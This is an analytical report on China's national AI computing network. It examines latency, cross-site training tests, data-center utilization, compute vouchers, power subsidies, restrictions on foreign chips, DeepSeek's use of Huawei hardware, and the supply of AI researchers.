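Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip over 2,000 kilometers takes at least 20 milliseconds. 环球网 reports that the eight hubs can already reach each other within 20 milliseconds. Users often wait longer, because they aren't at a hub. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) puts the delay between some regions and Shanghai at up to 100 milliseconds.

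What matters is how often a job has to wait for a reply from far away:

| Job | Round trips | Delay at 20 ms | Delay at 100 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-hour batch job | 1,000 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Chatbot answer that takes 10 seconds | 1 | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| AI agent that looks up 100 records in Shanghai, one by one | 100 | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Car at 108 km/h waiting for an instruction | 1 | 0.6 meters traveled | 3 meters traveled |

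Training a model at a single western site also works well. Sending 10 terabytes of data over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes just over two hours, or 0.3 percent of a month-long run. Computing for cars, factory controls and services that repeatedly query eastern databases is harder to move west. Chatbots are live services too, but their users wouldn't notice an extra 20 milliseconds, so delay is a weaker excuse for idle western data centers than 郭 suggests.

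According to 郭's figures, the west has 32.6 percent of China's AI compute and 11 percent of the demand, while the east has 55.9 percent of the compute and 74 percent of the demand. If total supply matched total demand, other regions would have to do about a quarter of the east's work. The project was supposed to move work out of the east in this way, so the imbalance is a failure only if the work doesn't move.

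Officials are also building compute close to users. 聯合新聞網 reports that Shanghai plans to reach 200,000 petaflops by 2027, up from 120,000 in January 2026. According to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, MIIT aims for city computing networks with a one-millisecond delay to reach more than 75 percent coverage by 2028. A signal can't travel between Shanghai and Guizhou in a millisecond, so this goal favors data centers in or near the cities.

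### What the announced sums cover

In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power and others. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) counts more than 70 transmission corridors between the hubs and other key regions. Three larger announcements followed:

| Announcement | What it covers | How firm it is |
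| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), June 2026 | A national network of AI data centers over five years | A draft plan, known from unnamed sources |
| 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion), July 2026 | New investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | An estimate cited by the NDRC |
| Party and State Council guidelines, October 2026 | New technologies and industries, including data centers | Official policy, but not a budget |

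*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on the draft plan. The NDRC would link China's scattered data centers by 2028, and China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* reports the larger estimate. Neither sum is a spending commitment, and adding them would probably count the same data centers twice. Over five years, 4 trillion yuan is about $120 billion a year. Goldman Sachs expected four Chinese technology companies to spend $102 billion in 2026. If the NDRC's figure includes private investment, total investment could reach it with little new state money.

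An integrated national computing network is only one of several goals in the October guidelines. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Zentralkomitee der Kommunistischen Partei und Staatsrat veröffentlichen Leitlinien zur Entwicklung von Spitzentechnologie* (2026), they also promote disruptive innovation and the use of AI in industry, and call for rules to deal with AI emergencies. Deutschlandfunk mentions no sum for any of these goals.

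More money would not remove the chip shortage. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) puts demand for domestic AI chips at more than 4.2 million a year and SMIC's capacity at about 2.6 million. A network that must use mostly Chinese chips will compete with AI laboratories for them. If those chips end up in half-empty provincial centers, the network will slow the development of the best Chinese models.

### Can distant data centers train one model?

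Liu Yunjie, chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wants the network to turn China's data centers into one supercomputer. In October 2026 he wrote in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart can be 98 percent as efficient as training at one site. He doesn't name the test behind this figure, but it is probably one his laboratory described a year earlier. Ginger River Review published an English translation of the article.

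In that test, described in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 101 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used 24 Nvidia H20 chips in two cities, Qingyang in Gansu and Hangzhou on the east coast, connected by more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber. They divided the model's layers into six groups that worked like stations on an assembly line, a method called pipeline parallelism. Only the results passed between neighboring groups had to cross the fiber between the cities.

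| Test | Seconds per step, one site | Seconds per step, two sites | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small batch | 60.7 | 68.4 | 89% |
| Small batch, sending data during calculations | 60.7 | 64.4 | 94% |
| Large batch | 210.4 | 214.8 | 98% |
| Small batch, with other traffic on the link | 60.7 | 171.1 | 35% |
| Small batch, link limited to 0.4 gigabits per second | 60.7 | 185.3 | 33% |

The batch is the number of text samples a model processes before it updates its parameters. 周 and colleagues reached 98 percent by raising the batch from 30 to 128, which made each step longer and reduced the share of it spent waiting for data. But only 24 chips shared that batch. A run with a thousand groups of 24 chips would need a batch a thousand times larger to keep each group equally busy. That would be about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per update, far too many for efficient training.

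The test also used very little compute. Each H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing power, so the test's 24 H20s had less combined power than four H100s. Slow chips make a network look more efficient because they spend longer calculating between data exchanges. If the chips had been as fast as H100s and the extra waiting had still been 4.4 seconds, efficiency would have been about 88 percent.

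The time to send data between sites is roughly

time = S / B + L

where S is the amount of data, B is the bandwidth and L is the delay caused by distance. How much each term matters depends on how developers divide the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits individual layers among chips, which then exchange results constantly. If a step needed 2,000 exchanges and each took 20 milliseconds, the chips would wait 40 seconds. 周 and colleagues keep this work inside a single server.
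- In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their updates. An update for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 40 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second, while 2,000 kilometers adds only 0.01 seconds. Bandwidth is the main obstacle here.
- Pipeline parallelism sends much less data and can manage with tens of gigabits per second, so it suits long distances best.

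The link must also be reliable. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5 percent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 percent brings it close to zero. When 周 and colleagues reserved capacity on their link, competing traffic slowed training by less than 3 percent. A private line can therefore solve much of the problem, but each large run would need a lot of reserved bandwidth.

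A test by China Telecom and Huawei is better evidence for large-scale training. It linked 1,024 chips at two sites 120 kilometers apart and lost only 3 percent of performance (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*). China could probably combine a few large data centers in the same region this way. Combining hundreds of small ones across the country is much harder because they have different chips, software and owners.

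周 and colleagues intend their system for companies that adapt an existing model with a few dozen chips, and even they don't recommend it for frontier models. They expect developers of the largest models to use at most three data centers, all in the same city and with the same chips. The state research institute CAICT, in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), likewise says that training a leading model from scratch requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centers can adapt or run models.

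The network has also listed far more compute than it can share. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, says about 70 percent of China's computing resources are in a common database, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). He expects selected companies to start sharing tasks over the next five years, and thinks seamless sharing could take one or two decades. At the end of 2025, the national platform could schedule 110,000 of the country's 1.59 million petaflops, or 7 percent, according to the figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

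The network can still be useful for smaller jobs. One pool in Zhengzhou offers customers more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026). A manager at the supercomputer maker Sugon told Guiyang Daily that better scheduling had raised use across the network from under 50 percent to full capacity. That claim is hard to believe without data, because even a well-run network needs spare chips for repairs and sudden demand.

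### How much of the capacity is in use?

Estimates of use vary widely because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71.4% (Study Times) | Racks in use, June 2026 | A full rack can hold old or idle equipment |
| 36.8% (赛格大道, citing CAICT) | AI chip-hours used as a share of those supplied, 2025 | It seems to leave out most chips |
| About 30% (赛格大道, citing Inspur) | Average use of compute in AI data centers | Even busy chips rarely reach full speed |

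The 36.8 percent figure is the share of chip-hours used, 1.4 billion out of 3.8 billion supplied. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply that many hours, but Chinese customers have bought about 1.5 million H20s alone. The figure therefore probably omits many of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves, which are likely to be the busiest.

郭 contrasts this 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of 1 percent in North American data centers. The two figures aren't comparable, because a rented rack counts as occupied even when its chips are idle for part of the day. China's rack occupancy of 71.4 percent is a fairer comparison. It implies a vacancy rate of 28.6 percent, which is still far higher than North America's.

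The averages also hide large differences between places. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports that only seven provinces have rack occupancy above 75 percent. 心智观察所's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) describes a computing center in western China, built for about 1,000 chips, where less than half the rack space was full and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used. The center therefore used at most 15 percent of its planned capacity, but cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

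### Why vacancy and scarcity coexist

Suppose 30 percent of a country's chips are good enough for large models and are in use 90 percent of the time, while the rest are in use 14 percent of the time. Average utilization is 36.8 percent, but a laboratory looking for good chips will find almost none free. China seems to be in a similar situation. 郭 reports that data centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle, partly because moving a model to unfamiliar chips can cost more than a customer saves on rent.

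Many buildings are unsuitable too. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, finds that older data centers often can't house AI servers and are expensive to convert. A rack with a 5-kilowatt power supply can hold several ordinary servers, but one server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts. Empty space in a data center with 5-kilowatt racks counts as vacancy even though no AI developer could use it.

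Local officials built many of these centers to meet targets for investment, racks and petaflops, according to 赛格大道. Customers, however, care about the hourly price of computing and whether their software runs. China had 458 tenders for AI computing projects in 2024, and even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. Many centers planned in 2023 and 2024 were meant for training models, but most companies soon decided to adapt or run existing ones instead.

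Some chips sit idle even after customers rent them. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that most customers other than model developers struggle to use a chip more than 20 percent of the time for a single purpose. Sharing chips among these customers could free a lot of compute, and the network is better suited to this than to training frontier models.

Data centers in western China can succeed when companies want to be there. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has cheap power and is close to Beijing, and has attracted DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. 赛格大道 describes growth there from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026, but the second figure includes planned capacity, so it doesn't show how much the city has built. The network's original idea, putting large data centers near cheap power, may still help the best Chinese models more than trying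 to pool small data centers.

### The warnings of late 2026

On a visit to Ulanqab on October 16, 2026, Xi praised its green computing industry but warned against blind competition and projects that ignore local conditions. On November 25 Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, criticized local state companies for buying low- and mid-range chips that can't keep up with large models. It also described a rush to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" before finding customers, and warned that failed projects could leave local governments with lasting debts.

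Those governments already have little room for losses. Their hidden debts fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, but Beijing has been replacing them with official bonds, which the governments also have to repay.

The fall in chip stocks on the day of the commentary is poor evidence that investors had changed their minds about demand for compute. In Hong Kong, the AI chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX lost 24.7 and 18.5 percent, and the foundry Hua Hong lost 17.3 percent. The day before the commentary, authorities had announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a supporter of its technology industry. The asset manager KraneShares blamed the losses on the investigation and on wider weakness in Asian AI stocks.

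Beijing is continuing with the network despite the warnings. Days after them, *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reported a government plan for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and faster links to areas with high demand. In May Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had already called for supply to match demand, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). Beijing seems to want fewer small centers and more large ones, which would suit AI laboratories if they get the chips.

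### How to recognize useful capacity

心智观察所 distinguishes five measures that people often call "utilization". Together they give a set of checks for any new data center:

1. How much of the rack space contains equipment?
2. Do the installed servers run continuously?
3. How hard do the chips work while they are on?
4. In training, how much time do the chips lose to waiting for data and recovering from faults?
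5. Do customers pay enough for the work to cover its cost?

A center can pass the first check and fail the other four. The fifth is the hardest to fake, as long as the customer isn't another part of the same local government and subsidies don't cover most of the bill.

For frontier AI, it also matters whether one laboratory can use at least 10,000 suitable chips together for months, at one site or a few nearby ones. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, would easily be large enough if Huawei delivers them.

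## Judging subsidized compute, cheap power and domestic-chip rules

New data centers do little for Chinese AI if developers can't afford to use the chips in them or don't trust those chips. Cities therefore give developers compute vouchers, and local governments cut the electricity bills of large data centers. Chinese authorities also press state-funded data centers and the big internet companies to buy Chinese chips.

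### What a compute voucher buys

The terms vary by city. The table uses the voucher guide from Shenzhen's science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2025), Hangzhou's 2024 AI measures, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

| City | Largest share of the bill | Yearly cap | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
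| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for companies less than a year old | 10 million yuan | Companies, universities and institutes that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year |
| Hangzhou | 30% on Chinese chips, 20% on others | 8 million yuan, with exceptions | Companies |
| Shanghai | 30% | None listed | Any organization that rents AI compute |

American Affairs gives much higher rates, up to 60 percent in Hangzhou and 80 percent in Shanghai. Its Shanghai figure comes from a February 2024 press report and may describe an older program. The cities' own documents are a better source, though the rates they list are also maximums.

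A new Shenzhen start-up that rents 5 million yuan of compute can save 3 million. An older company reaches the city's subsidy cap with a bill of 20 million yuan, of which it pays 10 million. UA.News' *Hong Kong holds about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China* reports that a server with eight H200s sold on China's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan in October 2026. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, or about 20 yuan an hour when spread over four years. At that rate, 20 million yuan buys a million chip-hours, enough to run about 460 chips for three months.

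A training run on 100,000 such chips for 90 days would take 216 million chip-hours and cost 4.3 billion yuan. The largest Shenzhen voucher would pay for 0.2 percent of it, and Shanghai's entire budget for compute vouchers, 600 million yuan, would pay for 14 percent. Vouchers would cover more of a smaller run. DeepSeek says the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 20 yuan an hour, the Shenzhen voucher would have paid for 18 percent of that run, not counting the experiments that came before it.

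The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) likewise concludes that vouchers suit small, specialized models and not large general ones. Hangzhou can help bigger developers by relaxing its cap for companies that build multimodal foundation models, which handle images and other data as well as text. But the city's whole voucher budget is 250 million yuan a year, or 6 percent of the cost of the example run.

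Shenzhen's vouchers have some sensible safeguards. They pay for training and for testing partly trained models, but not for serving customers. Two other rules make sham contracts harder. According to 深圳市科技创新局 (2026), the city pays the data center only after the center has done the work, and the data center and its customer may not have ownership ties.

Vouchers also don't add any chips. If every start-up in a city gets half its bill paid and the number of good chips stays the same, the start-ups can bid up rental prices until most of the subsidy goes to the data center's owner. Analyst Charlie Chai similarly says in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* that vouchers help with cost but not with scarcity. They should work better for less popular chips that stand idle.

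Hangzhou's higher subsidy rate for Chinese chips is meant to fill some of that capacity. American Affairs reports that Beijing also favors Chinese compute, covering 40 percent of its cost and 30 percent for foreign compute. The incentive is small. If a Chinese chip and an Nvidia chip both rent for 20 yuan an hour, a Hangzhou company pays 14 yuan for the Chinese chip and 16 for the Nvidia chip after the subsidy. The Chinese chip is the better deal only if it does at least 88 percent as much work, after accounting for any time engineers lose to unfamiliar software.

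Some cities also subsidize the use of finished models. Beijing E-Town, an industrial district in the capital, pays up to 65 percent of a company's bill for using them, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Unlike most compute vouchers, model vouchers bring revenue to the laboratories, but serving the extra users also requires chips.

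### How far cheap power makes up for weak chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for some of its largest data centers. Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* relays the report and explains that technology companies had complained about the cost of running Chinese chips, most of which use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

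Huawei's 910C needs about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's B200 for the same work, so halving the 910C's power price makes the two electricity bills about equal. But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year for each chip. That costs 5,500 yuan at an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The chip costs 187,500 yuan a year at the October 2026 price, up from about a third of that a year earlier. Electricity is therefore between 3 and 8 percent of the combined cost, and less once buildings and networks are included.

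The table uses the higher figure and sets the cost of a given amount of work on Nvidia chips at 100. The 25 percent in the last two rows is an assumption.

| Case | Hardware | Electricity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia chips | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Chinese chips, full-price power | 92 | 16 | 108 |
| Chinese chips, half-price power | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Chinese hardware 25% dearer, half-price power | 115 | 8 | 123 |
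| Chinese hardware 25% dearer, free power | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Even free electricity can't make up for hardware that costs a quarter more for the same work. The electricity discount saves about 5,500 yuan a year, or 22,000 yuan over four years, on enough Chinese chips to replace one H200. Scarcity did far more to make Chinese chips competitive, raising the unofficial price of an H200 by roughly 500,000 yuan in a single year.

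China's real advantage is how much power it can supply. The country added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, and more in 2025. Most of this was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity. If the 430 gigawatts averaged a fifth of their rating, they would supply 86 gigawatts. At a kilowatt each, the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 1.5 gigawatts, less than 2 percent of that supply.

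Trivium China argues that Beijing will "slingshot ahead" if it increases chip production before the United States solves its power shortage. That would be hard, since Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Until Chinese factories make many more chips, China can't use most of its spare power for AI.

### The rules against foreign chips

Beijing has restricted foreign AI chips through private guidance and case-by-case approvals, but it has never published a general ban. Outsiders know about the guidance and approvals mainly from unnamed sources.

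| Date | Reported step |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | MIIT asks Alibaba, ByteDance and others why they buy Nvidia's H20 instead of Chinese chips; data centers must buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers |
| November 2025 | New data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips |
| July 2026 | Leading AI companies may apply to buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total |
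| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent receive the first approved H200s |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval |

The August 2025 steps appear in Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*, and in PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. The November guidance is the strictest. Deccan Chronicle's *China Bans Foreign AI Chips From State-Funded Data Centres, Sources Say*, a Reuters report citing two sources, says regulators told data centers less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The sources didn't know whether the order applied nationwide. If it did, few projects would escape it, because most Chinese data centers have received some state money. Trivium China notes that leaving the guidance unpublished lets Beijing change its mind.

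Eight months later, Beijing partly relaxed its limits on buying Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to say how many chips they wanted and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

Very few chips followed. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. UA.News, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. The American permission covers only China and Macau, but US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, which may help explain why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong.

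### What the rules give up and what they gain

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than half as much processing power as all the AI chips that Chinese companies will make in 2026. Split evenly among six laboratories, they would give each one the 100,000 chips needed for the training run in the example above. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, but even half as many chips would matter to laboratories this short of compute.

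Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say a compute shortage is part of the reason work on new models has repeatedly slowed over the past year, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model in July. US export controls caused most of the shortage, but Beijing could have eased it by letting the H200s in.

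In return, Chinese chipmakers get a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia sold 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, Huawei 812,000 and Cambricon about 116,000. It names Huawei and Cambricon as the likely winners as Nvidia leaves. Government customers add to the demand for Chinese chips. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* reports that nine Chinese AI chips have passed a security review for use in sensitive sectors.

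Guaranteed demand does little for a company that already sells everything it can make. The Journal reports that Huawei's planned output of its latest chip falls far short of demand, so H200 imports would probably not have reduced its sales much in 2026. A protected market may still persuade chipmakers and their investors to pay for factories that open years later. It could also help weaker designers whose chips are idle, but laboratories have little use for those chips.

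The better argument for domestic-chip rules is that laboratories short of Nvidia chips have a reason to help fix Huawei's software. RAND describes a trade-off for Chinese companies between better models soon and resilience to sanctions later. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on whether the laboratories' work on Huawei's software leads to successful training runs.

### The DeepSeek test

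In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. People familiar with the matter told the paper that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips and that the trouble delayed the model. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed this account. If it is right, official pressure slowed one of China's best AI laboratories.

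A claim from June 2026 is more encouraging but is weaker evidence. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government, which says the team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training improves a model after its pre-training on a huge body of text. Pre-training usually needs many more chips working together for much longer. Shenzhen is also Huawei's home city, so its government has a clear interest in good news.

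Reports differ on whether DeepSeek has begun training its next model, V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) both describe a plan. TechNode traces it to a Chinese newspaper that cited several industry sources on November 3. Later in November, the Journal's unnamed sources said that DeepSeek was already training V5 on Ascend chips. Both could be true if DeepSeek has started with smaller trial runs. In mid-November the company began limiting its chatbot, including the length of documents it would accept, to free compute for training.

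The best-documented progress is in running trained models. DeepSeek has published programming libraries for Ascend chips, developed with Huawei's support, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*. In December it released the code for DeepInfer, its software for serving models to users, so other engineers can test it. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports DeepSeek's claim that each Ascend 950DT running DeepInfer can earn 118 yuan an hour.

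China has therefore shown that a leading laboratory can serve a model to many users on Huawei chips, but it has not shown that one can pre-train a frontier model on them. V5 would be strong evidence of this if DeepSeek published how many Ascend chips it used, how long it used them and how often the training run failed. A model that DeepSeek pre-trained on Nvidia chips and finished on Ascend would add little to what Shenzhen already claims. Even a successful V5 could arrive months later than it would have on Nvidia chips.

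### Do government contracts make better AI?

The most encouraging precedent for state purchasing comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares Chinese companies' software output before and after they won police contracts. Some police agencies had many surveillance cameras and could give a contractor a lot of video, while others had few. Companies hired by agencies with many cameras went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those hired by agencies with few. Since both groups had won police contracts, money and prestige alone are unlikely to explain the difference. A company could train its algorithms on police video and then reuse what it had learned in products for shops or banks.

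The finding applies poorly to language models. The police had video that no private company could collect, whereas language models learn largely from text and code that developers can gather without the state's help. Government files on medicine or law could improve specialized models, but China's laboratories mainly lack chips. A government contract does not supply more chips, and serving the government uses some of the chips they already have.

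Chipmakers are a closer match to the facial recognition companies, although they gain experience rather than data. Huawei can give every customer the fixes it works out with DeepSeek, much as those companies reused their algorithms. State-backed demand could therefore improve Chinese chips over several years while the laboratories that have to use them fall further behind.

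## Measuring the supply of frontier AI researchers

Laboratories short of good chips depend even more on researchers who can do a lot with few chips. China's supply of these researchers depends on how many it trains, how many return from abroad and how many stay, and the state uses different policies for each.

| Flow | Main state instruments | Best available measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
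| Training | University AI programs under a 2018 education ministry plan | Share of top conference authors with a first degree from China | 29% in 2019, 47% in 2022 |
| Return | Thousand Talents, Qiming, the K visa | Chinese researchers in the US who later moved to China | 10 of 100 in six years |
| Retention | Travel limits | Share of Chinese-educated top authors who work in China | 37% in 2019, about 60% in 2022 |

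The retention figures predate the travel limits, so they can't show whether the limits work.

### Counting conference authors

The longest-running dataset comes from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its researchers took a random sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions, and looked up where each author had studied and worked. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that the sample had 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. MacroPolo counts researchers as Chinese if their first degree is from a university in mainland China or Hong Kong.

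MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the share of authors educated in China rose from 29 to 47 percent in three years. Together with this finding, workplace figures from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* show where the additional researchers went.

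| Chinese-educated authors, as a share of all authors | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 16% | 16% |
| Working elsewhere | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 29% | 47% |

The first row assumes that nearly everyone working in China also studied there, which fits the 2019 data. Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States stayed at about 16 percent of all authors while the conference almost doubled in size. Almost all of the increase in the Chinese-educated share came from researchers working in China.

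The increase has two parts:

share working in China = share educated in China × fraction of them who work at home

This is 29% × 37%, or about 11%, for 2019 and 47% × 60%, or about 28%, for 2022. Both factors grew about 1.6-fold, so training more researchers and keeping more of them at home contributed about equally to the increase.

A 2026 update by Carnegie China, a research center of the Carnegie Endowment, finds that China has overtaken the United States in its share of top AI researchers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The 2022 figures differ from MacroPolo's 28 and 42 percent, so it is safer not to combine the two series.

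China's gain of 13.5 points is more certain than its lead of 6.4 points. With a sample the size of MacroPolo's in 2022, the margin of error would be about 10 points for a change between two years and 12 points for the gap between two countries in one year, so only the gain would exceed its margin.

The number of researchers in the United States can also grow while the US share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and about 5,300 in 2025. If papers divide between countries roughly as authors do, the US total of accepted papers rose from about 1,200 to 1,800, while China's tripled from about 700 to 2,100. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports a comment by the study's lead author, Damien Ma, that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States increased over those three years.

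### Training at home

In April 2018 the education ministry published an AI plan for universities, which called for new AI schools, textbooks and degrees that combine AI with other subjects. The next year the ministry approved the first AI bachelor's degrees, at 35 universities. By 2024 more than 500 universities offered one. If each admits 80 students a year, China will soon produce 40,000 AI graduates annually, although many of these degrees are probably renamed computer science programs with few qualified teachers.

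The new degrees can't explain China's rise in the conference data. Students who enrolled in 2019 graduated in 2023, a year after MacroPolo's second sample, and those who went on to a doctorate will mostly finish around 2028. The researchers in the 2022 sample came from older programs in computer science and mathematics, such as Tsinghua University's Yao Class, an elite computer science program that has existed since 2005.

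DeepSeek is the best-known product of this older system. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used the research catalog OpenAlex to trace the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions and 49 had a tie to an American one. Thirty-one of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

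The Hoover Institution extended the study in June 2026 to seven papers with 356 authors. It found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had never left Chinese institutions. The other 85 authors' affiliations are unknown. In the first study, such authors had published very little and were probably junior. If all 85 had trained only in China, the share would be 65 percent.

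Another reason the 53.5 percent may be too low is that OpenAlex seems to have merged some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, a cancer center and Boston Children's Hospital, where people are unlikely to have learned to train language models. They also say DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but he studied and built his businesses in Hangzhou. The same errors could exaggerate the accomplishments of authors with American ties, because a merged profile contains more papers as well as more countries.

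The main finding holds despite these problems, since correcting them would probably increase the number of authors who never left China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore reach or come close to the frontier with a team trained mostly at home. The finding is weaker evidence of how much those researchers learned from abroad, since they could read American papers in Hangzhou and some of their professors had studied in the United States.

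### Paying scientists to return

The Party's General Office launched the Thousand Talents Program in 2008. It offered 1 million yuan for living costs and at least 10 million to set up a laboratory, and had attracted more than 8,000 people in all fields by 2018, according to *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees*.

Young Thousand Talents, the branch of China's Thousand Talents Plan for scientists under 40, offered funding to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). *Has China’s Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in Science, evaluates the program's first four cohorts. Its sample was 721 awardees, including 339 with foreign doctorates who returned for at least five years and 73 who turned the offer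 down, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

Shi and colleagues first compared the people who accepted offers from the Young Thousand Talents program with those who declined. The figures are from SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the decision | Accepted | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
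| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The program recruited good scientists, but those who already had their own laboratories usually stayed abroad. Zweig, Kang and Wang (2022) ask in *The Best are yet to Come* whether the institutional culture of Chinese science keeps the best scientists away, a problem that more money would not fix.

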